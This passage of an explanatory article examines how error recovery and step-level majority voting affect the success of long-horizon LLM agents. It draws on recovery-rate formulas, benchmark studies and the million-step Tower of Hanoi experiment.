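| Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 14 steps |
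| 50% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 90% | 78% | 138 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 1,386 steps |

An agent that gets one step in twenty wrong can finish most 50-step tasks if it repairs nine errors in ten. The horizon depends on the share of errors left unrepaired. Raising the repair rate from zero to 10% lengthens the horizon by only about a ninth, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, as halving the error rate would.

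### Errors that do their damage later

Recovery works only if it comes before the error ruins the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run starts out sound. At each step it has some chance of becoming contaminated, meaning it contains an error that hasn't yet ruined the task. A contaminated run can return to the sound state, stay contaminated or fail for good.

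To illustrate the model, they set the chance of contamination at 3% per step and the chance that a contaminated run fails at 5% per step. The table shows what happens over 100 steps as the chance of repair per step rises. Its last column uses the simpler recovery formula.

| Chance of repair per step | Errors eventually repaired | Sound at step 100 | Sound or contaminated at step 100 | Recovery formula |
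|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 31% | 22% |
| 10% | 67% | 36% | 44% | 37% |
| 25% | 83% | 58% | 64% | 61% |

If an error has a chance g of being repaired at each step and a chance b of causing permanent failure, the agent eventually repairs a share g/(g + b) of its errors. With that share as r, the simple formula agrees closely with the three-state model. Only the ratio of g to b matters, so halving the rate at which errors do lasting damage helps as much as doubling the rate of repair. A firm could halve the rate of lasting damage without changing the agent by holding the agent's payments for a day.

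Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from several systems of cooperating agents. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on the contradiction. The agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the fault.

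The annotator was looking for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which almost rules out faults that an agent had fully repaired, so that last result doesn't mean that agents never recover. The unused evidence is more informative, because it suggests that many of these runs could have been saved.

### How often agents recover

Measuring r requires both successful and failed runs. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 986 runs on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%), typically within two steps. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors.

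Taken at face value, a recovery rate of 54.8% makes the horizon 2.2 times as long. With an error rate of 5% per step, it would raise success over 50 steps from 7.7% to 32%.

But the measured rate isn't quite the r in the formula, because Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired when the agent fixes the local problem, whether or not it completes the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every marked error, so 40.0% failed anyway. They also completed 20.6% of the runs in which they repaired none, so some unrepaired errors were harmless. Runs with only some errors repaired did no better, at 18.0%, as we would expect if one serious unrepaired error is usually enough to make a task fail.

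Recovery also depends on how clearly the environment shows that something is wrong. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents turned designs into working web pages. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI together corrected 70.3% of 590 errors. They corrected more than 85% of errors that produced a precise, compiler-style message, but only 17% of those that produced an ambiguous signal about the project's configuration. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a similar contrast across 2,620 runs. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but got stuck.

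Errors that produce no warning are much harder to repair. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary use of software tools, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. They restored the situation just after each error and let other models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with instructions for the repair. Full recovery meant fixing the error and completing the task without causing other damage. Where there was a user, the agent also had to admit the error.

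Passing the task was a poor sign that the agent had fixed its error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. An evaluator who estimated r from task success alone would count these 40 as repairs.

Agents also recover less often the further they continue past a mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from 619 failed runs on desktop tasks at different distances from the decisive mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 29% of cases when it restarted right after the mistake and in 18% when it restarted 20 steps later. At 25 steps, no model recovered. By then the screenshot of the mistake had dropped out of the agents' view, which held only the latest 20 screenshots. That result is less certain for the strongest models, since the published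 rates imply that Opus had only seven cases at that distance.

These rates are lower than the 54.8% partly because the starting points came from runs that had already failed, which mostly excluded the errors that agents fix easily. The higher figure is probably a better description of an agent's everyday errors, while the lower rates better describe the errors that still threaten the task once the easy ones are fixed.

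### Training that improves recovery

Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts whole tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared small models before and after such training. In a case study on tool use, they gathered 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call, about half from each version of the model. Each version then continued every partial run by one action. The trained model corrected the failed call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

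If those figures were the full recovery rates, the improvement would lengthen the horizon by about 24%. But they cover only the next action, and an agent that doesn't correct a call immediately may do so later.

Training didn't improve ordinary steps in the same way. Zhu and colleagues gave both versions identical situations in a programming task and a simple navigation game. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the navigation ones. When the researchers introduced an error first, those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training raised r but left ordinary step reliability about the same or slightly lower. An evaluator who measured only single steps from correct positions would have missed the gain.

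Repairs also use up turns, and the programming task normally allowed ten. With the full allowance, the smaller trained model solved 59.0% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the original. With a quarter of the allowance, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the original. A limit on turns can therefore hide an agent's ability to recover, and the recovery formula applies only when the agent has enough turns left to make repairs.

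### How recovery can sharpen the climb

With no recovery, the scale needed to go from 10% to 90% success grows by a factor of 21.9^(1/α), where α is the rate at which step errors fall with scale. Suppose the unrepaired share, 1 − r, also falls as a power law, with an exponent β. The rate of ruinous errors is the product of the two, so it falls with the exponent α + β, and the climb takes a factor of

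21.9^(1/(α + β))

| | No improvement in recovery (β = 0) | β is half of α | β equals α |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 22-fold | 8-fold | 4.7-fold |
| α = 0.5 | 480-fold | 61-fold | 22-fold |

If models of all sizes repair the same share of their errors, task success climbs at a smaller model scale, but the climb is no narrower, however large that share is. The climb narrows only if larger models repair a larger share of their errors.

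Some evidence suggests that better models repair a larger share of their errors. In Duan and colleagues' OSWorld runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.93 errors per run and repaired 45.6% of them, leaving 1.05 unrepaired. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1.01 and repaired 65.9%, leaving 0.35. Errors fell 1.9-fold and the unrepaired share fell 1.6-fold, so unrepaired errors fell about threefold. If both trends continued as power laws, the exponent for the unrepaired share (β) would be about 0.7 times the exponent for errors (α), and with an α of 1 the climb would take about a sixfold increase in scale. Two models from one developer are very weak evidence for an exponent, and they differ in training as well as in scale.

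A large improvement in recovery can also matter less than it seems. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired 18.74% of its faulty steps on tool-use tasks. Raising that rate to 54.8% would nearly triple it but lengthen the horizon only 1.8-fold, because the share of faulty steps left unrepaired would fall only from 81.26% to 45.2%. Recovery greatly lengthens the horizon only at much higher rates than these.

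Recovery might get worse as models improve. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-horizon agents, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to correct by itself. β would then be negative and the climb would widen. With an α of 1 and a β of −0.25, the climb would take a 61-fold increase in scale. Kimi K2.5 fits this pattern slightly, since it made fewer errors per run than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repaired a smaller share of them.

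Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors in their study could not be fixed with the tools available. If a fixed share of errors cannot be fixed, r eventually stops rising, and further progress depends on making fewer errors.

### Voting on each step

None of this produces a true threshold, because the climb still covers a range of scales. Voting can produce one.

The simplest version asks a model the same question repeatedly and stops when one answer is k votes ahead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse the case in which each step has one right answer, with probability p, and one wrong rival. The right answer wins with probability

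1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping its right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

| Lead required | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
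|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 votes | 99.86% | 77% | 23% |
| 5 votes | 99.998% | 88% | 12% |
| 10 votes | over 99.9999% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 20 votes | over 99.9999% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

If each vote has a better than one-half chance of being correct, adding votes brings the step as close to certain success as the developer likes. Adding votes makes the wrong answer almost certain if that chance is below one half, and has no effect if it is exactly one half.

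The effect is large over a long task. The next table shows the single-vote reliability a model needs to complete a 1,000-step task 10% and 90% of the time. The last column gives the increase in scale between the two, assuming α is 1.

| Lead required | Reliability for 10% success | Reliability for 90% success | Increase in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 99.77% | 99.99% | 22-fold |
| 3 votes | 88.3% | 95.5% | 2.7-fold |
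| 10 votes | 64.7% | 71.4% | 1.3-fold |
| 100 votes | 51.5% | 52.3% | 1.02-fold |

With a required lead of ten votes, a model 30% larger than one that nearly always fails would nearly always succeed. A chart of success rate against model size would rise very steeply, even with size on a logarithmic axis. Voting also makes the task much easier to complete, since the model no longer needs to be 99.99% reliable.

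In practice this threshold is not perfectly sharp, because the number of votes needed rises steeply as accuracy falls toward one half. To finish 90% of its 1,000-step tasks, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a five-vote lead, which takes about six votes per step. At 60% accuracy it needs about 115 votes per step, and at 51% more than 11,000. Voting would therefore be impractical on a limited budget for a model whose accuracy is only just above one half.

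The threshold is one half only when the right answer has a single rival. If the wrong votes are spread over many answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves this for a vote with a fixed number of samples. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the right answer's margin over its closest rival, so a margin half as large requires about four times as many votes.

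The idea is much older than language models. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His method, multiplexing, carries each signal on many parallel lines and repeatedly restores the majority value. According to *Odds Law* (2026), his result and later theorems show that redundancy and error correction can make a computation as reliable as desired if its parts are above some minimum quality. Von Neumann's problem was harder in one respect, because the parts that took the majority could also fail, whereas an ordinary computer program can count a language model's votes almost without error.

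Voting helps only if the copies do the same work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that when a team of agents divides a job into different subtasks, each subtask still has only one agent working on it. The job then succeeds only if every agent does, so the agents' success rates multiply just as the success rates of a single agent's steps do.

### A million steps without an error

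Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle on which Shojaee and colleagues had found that reasoning models' accuracy collapses. Their system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the method, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected votes until one reply was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because in early tests such replies often came from confused reasoning.

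The formula shows why a three-vote lead was enough. If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, its chance of a perfect run is effectively zero without voting, about 35% with a two-vote lead, and 99.9% with a three-vote lead.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of five votes to finish 1,000-step tasks nine times in ten, and a lead of eight for million-step tasks. Making a task a thousand times longer therefore takes about 1,600 times as many votes.

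Voting was only part of the reason for the success. Each call also started afresh with a short prompt that left out the model's earlier mistakes, which rules out self-conditioning. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per move also stayed about the same as they added disks. The result supports the view that models fail at large versions of this puzzle mainly because they make mistakes while carrying out a method they can follow. It provides little evidence about whether they could plan a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle.

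### What voting requires

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. Its steps are known in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied a method that reduces each one to a simple rule. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, that disk moves one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't involve it. A program can also check whether two replies match exactly. An agent repairing software has no such list of steps, and two good edits may look completely different.

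Keeping the cost low depends on dividing the task into small steps. If the model voted on blocks of several moves, a vote would count for the right answer only if every move in the block was right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that blocks of ten moves cost about 2.6 times as much as single moves, and blocks of 100 about 34,000 times as much.

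They also tried a task in which the system had to find its own steps. It multiplied five-digit and six-digit numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem in two, voting on how to split it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but long multiplication divides neatly into small parts.

Each call must also receive everything it needs from the last one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that over a million steps, the rate of information loss per handover must be about as low as the vote's failure rate, roughly one in a million. Passing on the positions of 20 disks loses nothing. An agent that passes on a summary of its work might lose something vital once in 10,000 handovers, and then even perfect voting would give only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps.

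The hardest condition to meet is that errors be nearly independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model attempt the same 10,000 moves twice, and it got none wrong both times. But at an error rate near one in 1,000, each trial would contain only about ten errors, too few to rule out moves that the model tends to get wrong. The full run did contain some of these moves. The first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent, and discarding suspicious replies reduced these cases but did not eliminate them.

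One move took 18 votes before the right answer won. In the sample replies that lost, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The two wrong answers shared this illegal move and differed only in how they recorded the new position, which split the wrong votes between them.

If the model had favoured one wrong answer at that move, extra votes would have made failure more certain. Whether voting works therefore depends on the model's accuracy at the worst step, but a developer usually knows only its average accuracy. If a model gets 99.99% of steps right on nearly every vote but reliably makes the same mistake on one step in 10,000, no number of votes will raise its success on a 10,000-step task above about 37%, because it lacks the skill those steps require.
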